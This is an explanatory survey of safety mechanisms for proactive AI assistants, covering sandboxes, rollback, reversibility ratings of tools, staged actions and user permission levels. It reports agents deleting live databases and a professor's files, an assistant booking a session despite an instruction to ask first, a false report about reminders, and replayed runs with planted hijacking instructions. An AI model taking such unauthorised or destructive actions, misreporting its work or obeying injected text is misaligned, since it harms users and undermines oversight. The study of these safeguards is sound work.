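| Copy of the files | The originals | The network, logins and other programs, unless something else blocks them |
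| Container | Files and processes outside it | The core of the operating system (the kernel), which the container shares with its host |
| Virtual machine | The host's operating system, since the machine runs its own | Any accounts, folders or network access the user gives it |
| Separate cloud computer | The user's own computer | Any data and logins the user sends there, which the provider may be able to see |

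A tool that only searches the web is probably enough for the suit search. If the assistant also added the rental to a spreadsheet of travel costs, it should work on a copy. Code from an unknown source should run in a container or, better, a virtual machine. A separate cloud computer makes sense for clicking through dozens of shop websites, because the assistant won't take over the user's mouse.

*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that copies a project in 0.7 to 6.3 milliseconds. The copy shares its data with the original, and the system duplicates a piece of data only when the agent changes it. The agent can edit and test freely inside the copy. It needs the user's approval, or a temporary permission the user has already given, only to merge its changes into the real project.

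The assistant needs a way to move work out of the sandbox, because the user eventually wants to use it elsewhere. A calendar entry for collecting a suit, for example, has to reach the user's real calendar. Patil and colleagues also point out that isolation doesn't ensure that the work matches what the user meant. A search for women's suits could stay entirely inside the sandbox and still be useless to a user who wears men's.

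A sandbox's isolation can fail, as it did in a July 2026 evaluation that METR investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### What GUMBO used

Shaikh and colleagues call GUMBO's execution sandboxed, but the only isolation mechanism they describe is the choice of tools. A prompt lists the available tools and asks Llama which ones would be useful. The model can answer without any tool, search the web, open a file, use a separate reasoning tool for difficult coding and maths problems, or generate an image. Users must turn on the external tools themselves.

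Judged by the five limits, this arrangement is uneven:

- Reading: GUMBO searches the user's real files through Spotlight, the Mac's built-in search. The prompt tells the model to open a file only if it certainly exists, which guards against invented filenames but not against opening a private document.
- Writing: none of the tools in the published prompt changes a file or an account.
- Network contact: GUMBO sends a request to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, when it needs a Google search or has to run code. Whatever the request contains leaves the servers that the researchers controlled.
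- Credentials and spending: these become an issue mainly if GUMBO can control a computer. It could do this through OpenAI's Operator, but Shaikh and colleagues disabled the feature in the trial because it was too slow and buggy and because they wanted fewer external dependencies.

For the suit search, the tool list works well as a sandbox because none of the tools lets GUMBO order a suit. It would work much less well with computer control turned on, since GUMBO could then use a browser to buy a suit as well as find one. The main safeguard left would be the design's rule against irreversible side effects. It is unclear how GUMBO would apply that rule, because the published version of the tool prompt, which is abridged, includes no question about side effects.

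The restrictions also explain some of GUMBO's failures, such as the missing reminders and the poor podcast outline, which it wrote without retrieving the podcast. More tools would have made both tasks possible but would also have given GUMBO more ways to do damage.

### Going back to an earlier state

An assistant that starts work before the user agrees will sometimes damage its own sandbox. While developing GUMBO, Shaikh and colleagues found that it proposed fixes for bugs in its own code. An assistant that tested such fixes might install a package that breaks everything else in the sandbox. To undo this, it needs a checkpoint, which is a saved state of the sandbox, and a rollback, which restores that state.

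The sandbox's state consists of the files on disk and the running processes, including their memory. Suppose a program has loaded a list of five suit shops from a file. The assistant saves a checkpoint, and the program then removes two shops from both the file and its memory. If the assistant restores only the file or only the program, the restored part will have five shops and the other will have three. The program may then go wrong in ways that are hard to trace, so the assistant has to restore both parts from the same moment.

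Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, present a sandbox that does this quickly. Existing systems tend to copy the whole state. In the code-repair tasks that Dong and colleagues studied, however, an average step changed only 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes:

1. It stores files in layers. A checkpoint freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top, which receives all later changes. A rollback switches back to the frozen layers.
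2. It makes a frozen duplicate of the running process. The duplicate shares memory with the original, and the system copies a page of memory only when one of them changes it. A rollback starts a new process from the duplicate.
3. It pairs the two. A checkpoint becomes available only when both parts are ready, and after a rollback the process waits until the files have switched too.

DeltaBox also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it has to discard the frozen duplicate to save memory.

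| Average time | Checkpoint | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

E2B and CubeSandbox are existing sandboxes that save whole virtual machines. An average code-repair run had about 26 checkpoints and 28 rollbacks, which would take 40 seconds with E2B. With DeltaBox, the rollbacks would take a twentieth of a second in total, and the checkpoints would cause no delay because they run while the agent waits for the language model's reply.

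Fast rollback is useful when an assistant tries many alternatives, such as testing ten possible fixes for a bug and keeping the one that works. It hardly matters for a single suit search, because the assistant could throw the sandbox away and start again without the user noticing.

DeltaBox restores only what is inside the sandbox. If the assistant has sent a shop a message, the rollback removes the assistant's record of sending it but not the message, so the assistant might send it again. Dong and colleagues say that an agent can safely repeat a download after a rollback, but a change to a remote database needs the other side's cooperation. Wu and colleagues disable the network in Caper because a rollback can't undo anything that has left the container.

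### A search that gives the user away

Looking something up can disclose private information even though it changes nothing. A search company that receives the query "suit rental Chicago 14 June 44 long under $80" learns where the user will be and when, what size they wear and roughly what they can afford.

Other inferences are more sensitive. In the GUMBO trial, the system correctly inferred that a participant was unhappy with their job. An assistant might reasonably respond by searching for vacancies, but this would disclose the user's state of mind to a search company and, on a work computer, perhaps to the employer. The assistant would be taking that risk without the user having decided to, and a rollback could not take back the query once it was sent.

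Disabling the network, Caper's remedy, would prevent the disclosure but also the search. Wu and colleagues add that a sandbox can safely allow access to approved sites such as package registries, because a rollback removes whatever was downloaded into the container. The rollback does remove the download, but the request has still gone out, and in a web search the request is the sensitive part.

With the suit, the assistant could search for "suit rental Chicago" and apply the date, size and budget inside the sandbox. It would have to read more pages, but that only takes more computing. With the job search, even the vaguest query reveals the important fact, so the assistant should wait until the user asks before searching.

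### A task that needs the user's login

Suppose the user has an account with a rental shop that stores their measurements and gives them a discount. The assistant has to log in to see the right price, and because no sandbox can make a private copy of the shop's database, it will then be working on the real account.

One partial solution is to keep the password out of the sandbox. *Aegis OS* uses placeholders for this, and Patil and colleagues propose something similar. The assistant works with a placeholder, and a component outside the sandbox can substitute the real password when a request goes to an approved site. A malicious web page then can't trick the assistant into revealing the password, since the assistant never has it.

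Placeholders prevent theft of the password but not misuse of the account. If the shop stores the user's card details, an assistant with a valid placeholder might still be able to place an order. A read-only login would be safer. Patil and colleagues give the example of letting an assistant read emails but not send them. Many shops don't offer read-only logins, though, and even these can leave traces, such as a security alert about a new device.

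For unrequested work, the assistant can usually stop at the login page. It can find the shop, note that members get a discount, and wait for the user to respond before going further. This is slightly less convenient for the user, but it keeps the assistant from entering an account based on a guess about what the user wants.

### Results that go out of date

A result that was correct when the assistant produced it may be wrong by the time somebody uses it. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in agents that operate a computer through screenshots. They call an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent saw but something other than the agent has since made it invalid. For example, a pop-up may have covered the button the agent was about to click. On OSWorld, a widely used test of such agents, they report an average gap of 6.51 seconds between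 looking and acting.

The NightWatch system has a small model monitor the screen while the main model reasons. If the target of a planned click disappears, NightWatch cancels the click and makes the agent check the screen again. It also stops outdated reasoning and adjusts waiting times. On a set of changing web pages, NightWatch raised the agent's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%.

A proactive assistant has a much longer gap between finishing the work and showing it to the user. GUMBO might find a suit at nine in the morning, and the user might not open the card until the evening. Watching the shop's website all day would be wasteful, so the assistant needs to check the result again when the user opens the card.

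Research on speeding up agents offers two models for such a check. In *AOSpec* (2026), agents run likely next steps early, in isolated copies of their environment. The system accepts a prepared step only if the agent chooses that action and the environment is still the version that was copied. Each time it accepts a change, it discards the outstanding copies. This is safe, but it would be far too strict for an assistant that prepares things for a person, because the user's computer changes every few seconds and any prepared result would soon be invalid.

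The system in *TomasuLLM* (2026) keeps a more detailed record, which lists every file the early work read, wrote, or looked for and didn't find. The system checks this record before making the result visible. A similar record for the suit list would include the date on the invitation, the user's size, and each shop's price and stock. The assistant could then keep the list when the user edits an unrelated document and discard it when the wedding moves to another weekend. Price and stock are harder to check because a shop's website has no version number to compare. The assistant would have to visit the page again, and until it does, the card should show the time of the search.

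Prepared changes to a document raise the same problem. Suppose the assistant adds $80 for a suit to a copy of the user's travel budget, and the user edits the original in the meantime. Replacing the original with the copy would erase the user's edits. The software in *Aegis OS* uses a three-way merge, which compares the original version, the assistant's version and the user's current one. The merge can detect that the user and the assistant changed the same cell, but not that the user has borrowed a suit and no longer needs the $80.

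## Which actions can be undone

GUMBO's design rules out irreversible side effects, such as ordering a suit. But a shop might cancel the order for free or for a small fee. The rule also seems to allow a web search, although nobody can take back the query. Shaikh and colleagues state the rule in one sentence, without defining "irreversible" or specifying who decides which actions qualify.

### Four classes of action

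Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, offer a definition. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working, such as a user who mentions a brother's suit after the assistant has already reserved one. How much trouble this causes depends on what the agent has done so far:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | The action leaves everything outside the agent as it was | Reading a shop's web page |
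| Reversible | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Nothing restores the earlier state exactly, but a later action leads to an acceptable one | Renting a suit, then cancelling for a fee |
| Irreversible | No later action makes up for it, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of a file |

Formally, an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that

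$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Here exec(*a*) is the effect of action *a* on the world, and id means no change, so doing the action and then its inverse leaves the world unchanged.

By these definitions, ordering the suit is compensable if the shop accepts cancellations, so GUMBO's example of an irreversible action may not be irreversible. The line between the last two classes also depends on the user, because a $15 cancellation fee may be acceptable to a lawyer but too expensive for a doctoral student.

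Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which is misleading. An idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or twice. Setting the suit budget to $80 is idempotent, but it still changes the budget.

### What the agent believes and what it has changed

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the information and beliefs in the agent's context, which developers can always restore by cutting the context back to an earlier point. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself, which restoring the context does not undo.

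*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a way to undo changes to an agent's memory. The system saves a version of the agent's whole long-term memory at every write, and the user can ask for an earlier version in ordinary language. It doesn't attempt to undo changes in outside services. If such an assistant had ordered a rental suit and the user told it to "undo the suit thing", it might forget the suit while the order remained in force. This could be worse than having no undo, because the assistant could no longer remind the user to cancel. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, and the agent keeps information from the abandoned attempt.

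A restored agent may also repeat a request it has already sent. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, that the agent tends to word the request slightly differently the second time. A shop, for example, then receives what looks like a new order instead of a duplicate. To prevent this, the software can record every irreversible effect and, after a restore, reuse the recorded result instead of sending the request again.

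Other people's knowledge is part of the world state too. If the assistant tells the user's friend that the user can't afford a suit, no developer can make the friend forget it.

Zhai and colleagues derive from their definitions that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no algorithm can avoid some loss. If the action is irreversible, the new wishes may be impossible to satisfy. The proof only restates the definitions, but the result matters in practice because a smarter model can't unsend an email. It may send fewer mistaken emails, but reducing the harm from mistakes requires different tools, such as a shop with free cancellation, or doing the irreversible steps last.

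They also propose measuring a task by the share of its available tools that either change nothing or are reversible. For GUMBO's trial this share would be 100%. They infer that if the share is 50%, at least half of the agent's actions will be hard to undo, but this holds only if the agent uses each tool equally often. An agent with one tool for searching and another for ordering might search twenty times and order once. The measure also doesn't work for general tools, because an agent that controls a computer can use the same clicking tool to turn a page or place an order.

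### Rating 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply a similar scheme to real software. They rated 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside programs. Their scheme has five levels:

| Level | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | 31 |
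| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | 115 |

R3, which includes changes to passwords, access rights and physical objects, has no counterpart in Zhai and colleagues' scheme. If a shop has posted the suit to the user's old address, for example, somebody has to phone the courier.

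R1 has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever is undoing the action must already have the right to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes might meet the first requirement, but an assistant without permission to edit the file can't use it to undo the change.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 49 are restorable or compensable. GUMBO's rule would exclude most of the 203 tools, with 115 excluded if "irreversible" means R4 alone and 154 if it also includes R3.

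The researchers drafted these ratings with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a rating for 148, matching the draft for 75, going higher for 67 and lower for six. The two sets of ratings agreed least on the restorable level. All 31 tools drafted at that level were in the review, and Sufi kept one there and moved the other 30 higher. Part of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would be able to reverse it. The disagreement matters because an assistant that acts without asking needs to know which changes it can undo. Neither set is a reliable standard, since Sufi approved most of the new ratings in batches from an AI's proposals.

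Tool makers can also label their own tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into levels for the 481 tools they could compare. The levels differed from their draft ratings for 118 tools (24.5%). The hints placed 20 tools in the two lowest levels that the draft rated R2 or above, and did the reverse for 41. The draft rated ten tools with a read-only hint as irreversible. The hints also can't mark an action as compensable, so they don't distinguish a refundable order from a final one.

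### The same call in different classes

A tool's name often isn't enough to determine its level. During the review, an AI recommended R0 for a tool that searches a web page, missing an option that writes the output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore also reads a call's arguments, the details the assistant fills in, such as a recipient or filename. It starts at the level of the tool's most serious possible effect and lowers it only if the arguments match a specific safe form. It assigns R4 to calls it doesn't recognise.

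Many everyday actions can fall into more than one class:

| Action | Easier to undo | Harder to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email | Save it as a draft | Send it |
| Add a calendar entry | Only the user can see it | Guests receive an invitation |
| Delete a file | A complete backup exists | It was the only copy |
| Rent a suit | The cancellation deadline is tomorrow | The deadline was yesterday |
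| Disclose private information | It was a password, which the user can change | It was the user's wish to leave their job |
| Edit a document | Nobody has touched it since | The user has built on the edit |

Zhai and colleagues classify sent emails as compensable because the agent can send a correction. But Waghmare and Sufi classify intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. The right classification depends on what the email contains. A correction repairs nearly all the damage if the assistant gave a shop the wrong time for a fitting, but would only draw attention to the mistake if the assistant told the user's employer about a job search. A classifier that uses only the tool and the recipient can't distinguish these cases.

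Calendar invitations are a borderline case even within one scheme. When a change incidentally sends notifications, Waghmare and Sufi rate it by how recoverable the change itself is, but they acknowledge that a reviewer who counts every notification might choose a higher level. Counting the notifications seems wiser for an assistant that acts unasked. Deleting an invitation to a suit fitting removes the entry, but a guest may already have moved a meeting to make room for it.

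For a refundable purchase, one can calculate whether acting early is worthwhile. Suppose the last suit in the right size costs $80 to rent, cancelling costs $15, and there is a 40% chance that the user wants it. The expected cancellation fee is 0.6 × $15 = $9. Reserving the suit is worthwhile only if securing it is worth more than $22.50 to a user who wants it, since 0.4 × $22.50 = $9. The user would still have to agree to let the assistant spend money this way. After the cancellation deadline, the possible loss rises from $15 to $80.

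Changing a disclosed password stops anyone from using it again, but it doesn't reverse anything someone has already done with it. This is probably why Waghmare and Sufi don't let anyone lower the rating of a disclosure, however good the backups are.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

An action's class can also depend on what the assistant has already read. A web search reveals little at the start of a session, but after the assistant has read the user's messages, a search could send their contents to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore classifies any call that could send data out as R4 once the assistant has read data in that session, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

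To test this, they took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted the points at which different rules would have paused for the user's approval. Some of the runs contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 of these, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action:

| Rule | Attacks that trigger a pause, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 ordinary runs |
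|---|---|---|
| Pause before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause before any action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility levels, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |
| Reversibility levels, with web visits as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |

The five levels alone did no better than pausing before every write. All 11 additional catches came from treating web visits as possible leaks, a disclosure rule that could work without the levels.

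Sorting actions by reversibility led to almost no reduction in pauses in the replay, although in principle it should also reduce them by letting an assistant make restorable changes without asking. Even simulating a saved copy of each eligible file removed only one pause from the ordinary runs. But about 96% of the pauses in those runs came from customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and phone companies, where there are few private files to save. An assistant that mostly edits its user's own documents might benefit much more.

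### Saving the earlier state

Saving a copy first can make a deletion reversible, but only if the copy exists when the deletion happens. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the software must confirm the save first, and if the save fails, the action goes back to its original level. The copy must also last until the user notices the mistake. If the software keeps copies for a week and the user notices after two, the deletion can no longer be undone.

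A good copy can still do damage when someone restores it. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later change to the same file, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing else changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit undone | Edit undone | Edit undone |
| A change to another paragraph | Later change lost | Left for a person to resolve | Edit undone, later change kept |
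| A change to the same line | Later change lost | Left for a person to resolve | Left for a person to resolve |

All four versions of the test file gave the same results. If the file were the user's travel budget, restoring the saved copy would remove the assistant's $80 entry for a suit and any hotel and train entries the user had added since.

Zhai and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this case, because it describes an action followed immediately by its inverse. If the user makes an edit *b* in between, a good undo should leave only the user's edit:

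$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(b) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{exec}(b)$$

Restoring the whole file fails this test, and a check that compares the file only with its original version would miss the failure. The same thing happened with a database after the agent created a table and another writer added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its original state, but it also deleted the other writer's row.

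Undo commands can also restore less than they appear to. Git, a program that tracks versions of code, has a command that undoes a saved change. When the researchers used it during an unfinished merge of two versions, it restored the files but not Git's record of the merge.

Closing a browser tab can lose a half-written message. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into test pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty one. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. All three restored the text when the page itself saved every change locally. Waghmare and Sufi didn't automate the three browsers in the same way, so the differences may not be due to the browsers alone. An assistant that closes tabs would need to know how each website stores its drafts, which it usually won't.

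### Staging a change until the user approves

The assistant can often avoid having to undo an action by staging it, which means preparing it where it has no effect until the user approves it. For example, it can write an email and leave it in the drafts folder, or put a suit in a shopping basket without checking out. If the user then borrows a suit instead, the assistant only has to empty the basket.

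An assistant can stage an action only if the service it is using can hold that action unfinished. A shopping basket usually doesn't reserve the items in it, so the last suit may sell while the assistant waits. Staged work can also be less private than it looks, because collaborators may see a draft in a shared document and a shop may email a reminder about an abandoned basket.

*GoEX* (Patil and colleagues, 2024) proposed acting first and checking afterwards, with an undo and "damage confinement" to limit the harm from mistakes. It presented this as a vision with open research questions. Later work has concentrated on what to do when an action cannot be undone exactly.

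### Compensating for what has already happened

Compensation comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, long operations made of smaller steps, each with a compensating step. If the operation fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose an assistant rents a suit, books a taxi to collect it, and tells the friend when the suit will arrive. If the wedding then moves to another weekend, the assistant sends the friend a correction, cancels the taxi, and then cancels the suit.

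The user can review the compensating steps before approving an action only if the system has worked them out by then. According to *POLAR* (2026), a 2025 system called SagaLLM has a language model write the steps when it plans the work. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of the actions it has taken and reverses them if something goes wrong. In both, the user can examine the recovery only after the fact. *POLAR*'s own system derives a recovery sequence before the action from a formal description of how the objects involved relate to each other, and shows it to the user before approval. A request for approval could then read "Rent this suit for $80. To undo: cancel by Wednesday, $15 fee," so the user would know the deadline and fee for cancelling before agreeing to the rental.

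*Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate apps through the screen, builds its compensation plan only from the record of actions that went through. If an assistant relied instead on a false account of its own actions, like GUMBO's report about reminders, it would try to cancel reminders that didn't exist. It could also overlook an order that its account left out.

When the user's wishes change, the agent must also decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues have it find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new wishes, return to the point just before it, undo what it can from there on, and continue with a new plan. They tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event, in 1,008 runs across five methods. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5:

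| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on under the new instructions without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Going back to the earliest conflict produced results about as good as starting again and wasted far less work. An agent that knew about the change from the beginning did better, scoring 3.79, so even good recovery didn't make up for starting with the wrong instructions.

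But the method can undo too much. If the assistant rents a suit and then books a flight, and the user no longer needs the suit, the published algorithm would cancel the flight too, because it was booked later. The experiment hardly tested this, since on average there was less than one step to throw away. A personal assistant would often do better to cancel only the suit.

### How rare rollback is

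Ding and colleagues classified 435 works related to agents that keep information over time. Only 27, about 6%, provide a way to roll back decisions that relied on stored information, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving it. No work in the set reports how often recovery from corrupted information succeeds or what resources it takes.

The count of 27 probably overstates the options open to an assistant that has ordered the wrong suit, because it combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last is even rarer.

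The survey covers only part of the field, so the exact share depends on which works the researchers included. But they deliberately searched for work on rollback and related topics, so the survey is unlikely to understate how common such work is. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments provide the kind of measurement Ding and colleagues found missing, though only on small artificial files and databases.

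### A deleted database

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. The title quotes the agent's message to the developer, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups saved only part of the data.

The mistake was in the command's argument, which specified the live database instead of a test database. Wiping a test database is routine because a developer can normally refill it with test data. Wiping the live database could not be undone for any data missing from the backups. The backups therefore did not meet Waghmare and Sufi's first requirement, a complete record of the earlier state.

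The case also shows the risk of letting the agent decide what is reversible. Claude believed it was working on a test database, so it would presumably have said the operation was safe if asked. A classifier that relied on the agent's description of the database would have made the same mistake. Antipov draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions, and restricting them would have been more dependable here than relying on judgement. If the agent had held only the test database's password, the operation would have failed with an error message.

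Agents have also deleted data during much milder tasks. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. The agent told the professor, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." Renumbering pages seems reversible, so the software has to check each command the agent runs as well as the request.

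Watching the agent gives little protection. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Someone watching the screen would have had little chance to read and understand the command in time to stop it. The backup has to exist before the agent starts, in a place where the agent can't delete it.

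## How far an assistant may go without asking

An assistant may have no right to make a change even if the change is trivial to undo. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do et al., 2026) describes a user who takes a language class after work and keeps putting off revision. The user connects an assistant to the class app and a calendar to let it book 15-minute review sessions, and gives it one instruction: "Always get my confirmation before you add any review session or reminder." On the second day, the assistant proposes a session and books it after the user agrees. On the fourth day, it books another without asking and then reports the booking.

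The assistant did what the user had told it not to do, even though the slot was free, the details were correct, and the user can delete the entry in seconds.

Users may also permit actions that are hard to undo. In another of their scenarios, a user called Jordan lets the assistant spend £160 on a monitor and a cable, which is harder to reverse than a calendar entry. GUMBO's rule against irreversible side effects therefore limits the damage an assistant can do, but it doesn't determine what the user has agreed to.

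### Prepare, suggest, execute

Intervention depth is how far the assistant goes by itself. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Depth | What the assistant does | With the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Gathers or organises material without showing it or changing anything | Finds three shops and keeps the list |
| Suggest | Presents its help for the user to review | Shows the list, or offers to reserve the grey suit |
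| Execute | Acts without any further confirmation | Reserves the grey suit |

The last definition includes the word "further" because a user may have authorised an action in advance. If a user said last week "reserve anything suitable under $80", the assistant can execute the reservation without asking again. GUMBO does not reach execution in the suit example. Shaikh and colleagues call its search "execution", but on this scale the search is preparation and the card with the results is a suggestion.

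How far an assistant should go without asking can differ between tasks, even for the same person. Oh and colleagues mention a developer who lets an assistant edit test code freely but wants to review every change to the application itself. If the developer starts reviewing the test edits too after the assistant makes several mistakes, their trust has probably fallen.

### Where permission comes from

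An assistant that wants to reserve the suit could rely on any of four kinds of evidence that the user agrees, and each has a weakness:

| Source | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule | "You may reserve suits under $80" | The user wrote it before seeing this suit, which may be non-refundable |
| Approval of one action | The user taps "approve" on this reservation | The user may not have read the request |
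| Past acceptance | The user approved the last two reservations | Those were different reservations |
| Inference from behaviour | The user has opened the shop's page five times | Wanting a suit is different from agreeing to pay for it |

Standing rules that let an assistant run commands without asking tend to be too broad. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval unless a rule covers the command. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of the rules allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

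Standing permission to act is safer if it has exceptions. In the Claude extension for Chrome, a user can choose to always allow actions on a website. According to Anthropic, Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation.

The language learner's assistant would have been wrong to treat past approval as a precedent. On the second day the user approved a session with the words "Go ahead with this one", and on the third day repeated the rule about asking.

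What an assistant infers from a developer's behaviour is the weakest reason for it to do more without asking, but a decent reason to do less. An assistant that wrongly infers that the developer has become more cautious asks a needless question, while one that wrongly infers that the developer has become more relaxed makes a change nobody authorised. An assistant could therefore narrow its permissions based on behaviour but widen them only when the developer explicitly says so.

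### PARE: no tools for acting until the user accepts

PARE, a simulator published in April 2026, relies entirely on approval of each proposal. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, one language model plays a person using a phone and another plays the assistant, which has three modes:

1. Observe. The assistant follows the user's actions and notifications. It can read every app but change nothing, and it ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal.
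2. Await confirmation. The assistant does nothing until the user responds.
3. Execute. If the user accepts, the assistant gets full access to all the apps in the scenario. It works alone until it finishes or finds the task impossible. If the user rejects the proposal, it goes back to observing.

The assistant has no tools for changing anything until the user says yes, which protects the user even if the assistant has poor judgement. After that, the user has little protection. In the formal definition, the user accepts a plan, which is a list of actions, but in the working system the assistant receives a goal and every tool. A user who accepts "reserve a suit for the wedding" also gives the assistant the tools to message a friend, and the design has no second check on how it uses them.

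The simulated user can accept a proposal, reject it, or look for more information before deciding, which the researchers call "gather context". The third response is common because the user and the assistant see different information. When an email arrives, the user gets a shortened notification, as on a real phone, while the assistant gets the full text. The assistant might therefore propose renting a suit for a wedding that the user hasn't read about yet. The researchers take a "gather context" response as a sign that the assistant made its proposal too early.

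| Assistant | Accepted directly | Rejected | Gathered context | Simulation ended first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 72.1% | 7.8% | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.6% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5 | 64.1% | 7.4% | 23.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0% | 6.4% | 74.7% | 2.8% |

Gemma, a small model, has the lowest rejection rate of the four, but only because the user responded to three quarters of its proposals by gathering context. Most proposals that got this response also have no known outcome. Of Claude's proposals in this group, the user later accepted 29.8% and rejected 4.6%. For the remaining 65.6%, the simulation reached its ten-turn limit before the user decided.

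The acceptance rates depend heavily on which model plays the user. In a smaller test with 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini, the usual simulated user, accepted 79.8% of Claude's proposals, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 49.5%. Claude had the highest acceptance rate with every simulated user, which fits the researchers' conclusion that the order of the assistants stays the same whoever plays the user. But the order for completed tasks did change. Claude led Gemini 3 Flash by more than ten points when GPT-5-mini played the user, but Gemini completed more tasks than Claude when Qwen 3 4B did (44.5% against 36.5%).

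A simulated user is never tired or distracted. The researchers acknowledge that some real people would accept proposals without checking them, which their simulation doesn't model. This is a serious gap for a design in which a single acceptance authorizes everything.

### Proactivity-Gym: matching the depth the user wants

PARE's assistant asks every user about every task, so it can't show whether an assistant would adapt to somebody who has told it not to ask. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, published in September 2026, partly to test this. It has ten handwritten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days, and three versions of the user in each. In Jordan's scenario, the three versions want the following:

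| | Save a purchase plan | Buy the monitor and cable for £160 | Submit a claim for a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Ask first | Ask first | Ask first |
| Planner | Go ahead | Ask first | Ask first |
| Operator | Go ahead | Go ahead | Ask first |

Approval is narrower here than in PARE. The assistant must list the actions it proposes, and fixed rules decide which of them the simulated user approves. A language model only writes the reply, so a friendly answer can't grant extra permission by accident. If several actions need approval together and the assistant leaves one out, the user approves none of them.

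The researchers tested nine models in up to three harnesses each. (A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and permissions.) This made 23 combinations, and each went through every version of every scenario three times, for a total of 2,070 runs. They used four measures:

- Task capability, from 0 to 100, covers whether the assistant recognised what the user needed and did the work well.
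- Temporal allocation is the share of runs in which the assistant dealt with the more urgent of two competing tasks and explicitly postponed the other.
- Depth agreement is the share of tasks in which the assistant chose the depth that this user wanted.
- Judged trust is a rating from 1 to 5 by two AI models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which read the user's preferences and the log of the interaction.

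The table shows five of the nine models, with each model's results averaged over its harnesses:

| Model | Task capability | Temporal allocation | Depth agreement | Judged trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 51.7% | 52.4% | 4.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 16.7% | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 17.8% | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 6.3% | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2% | 42.1% | 1.85 |

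Opus 5 has more than three times the task capability of the smallest Qwen model, but its depth agreement is only about ten points higher. Evidently, a model that is much better at the work is only a little better at judging how much of it the user wants done.

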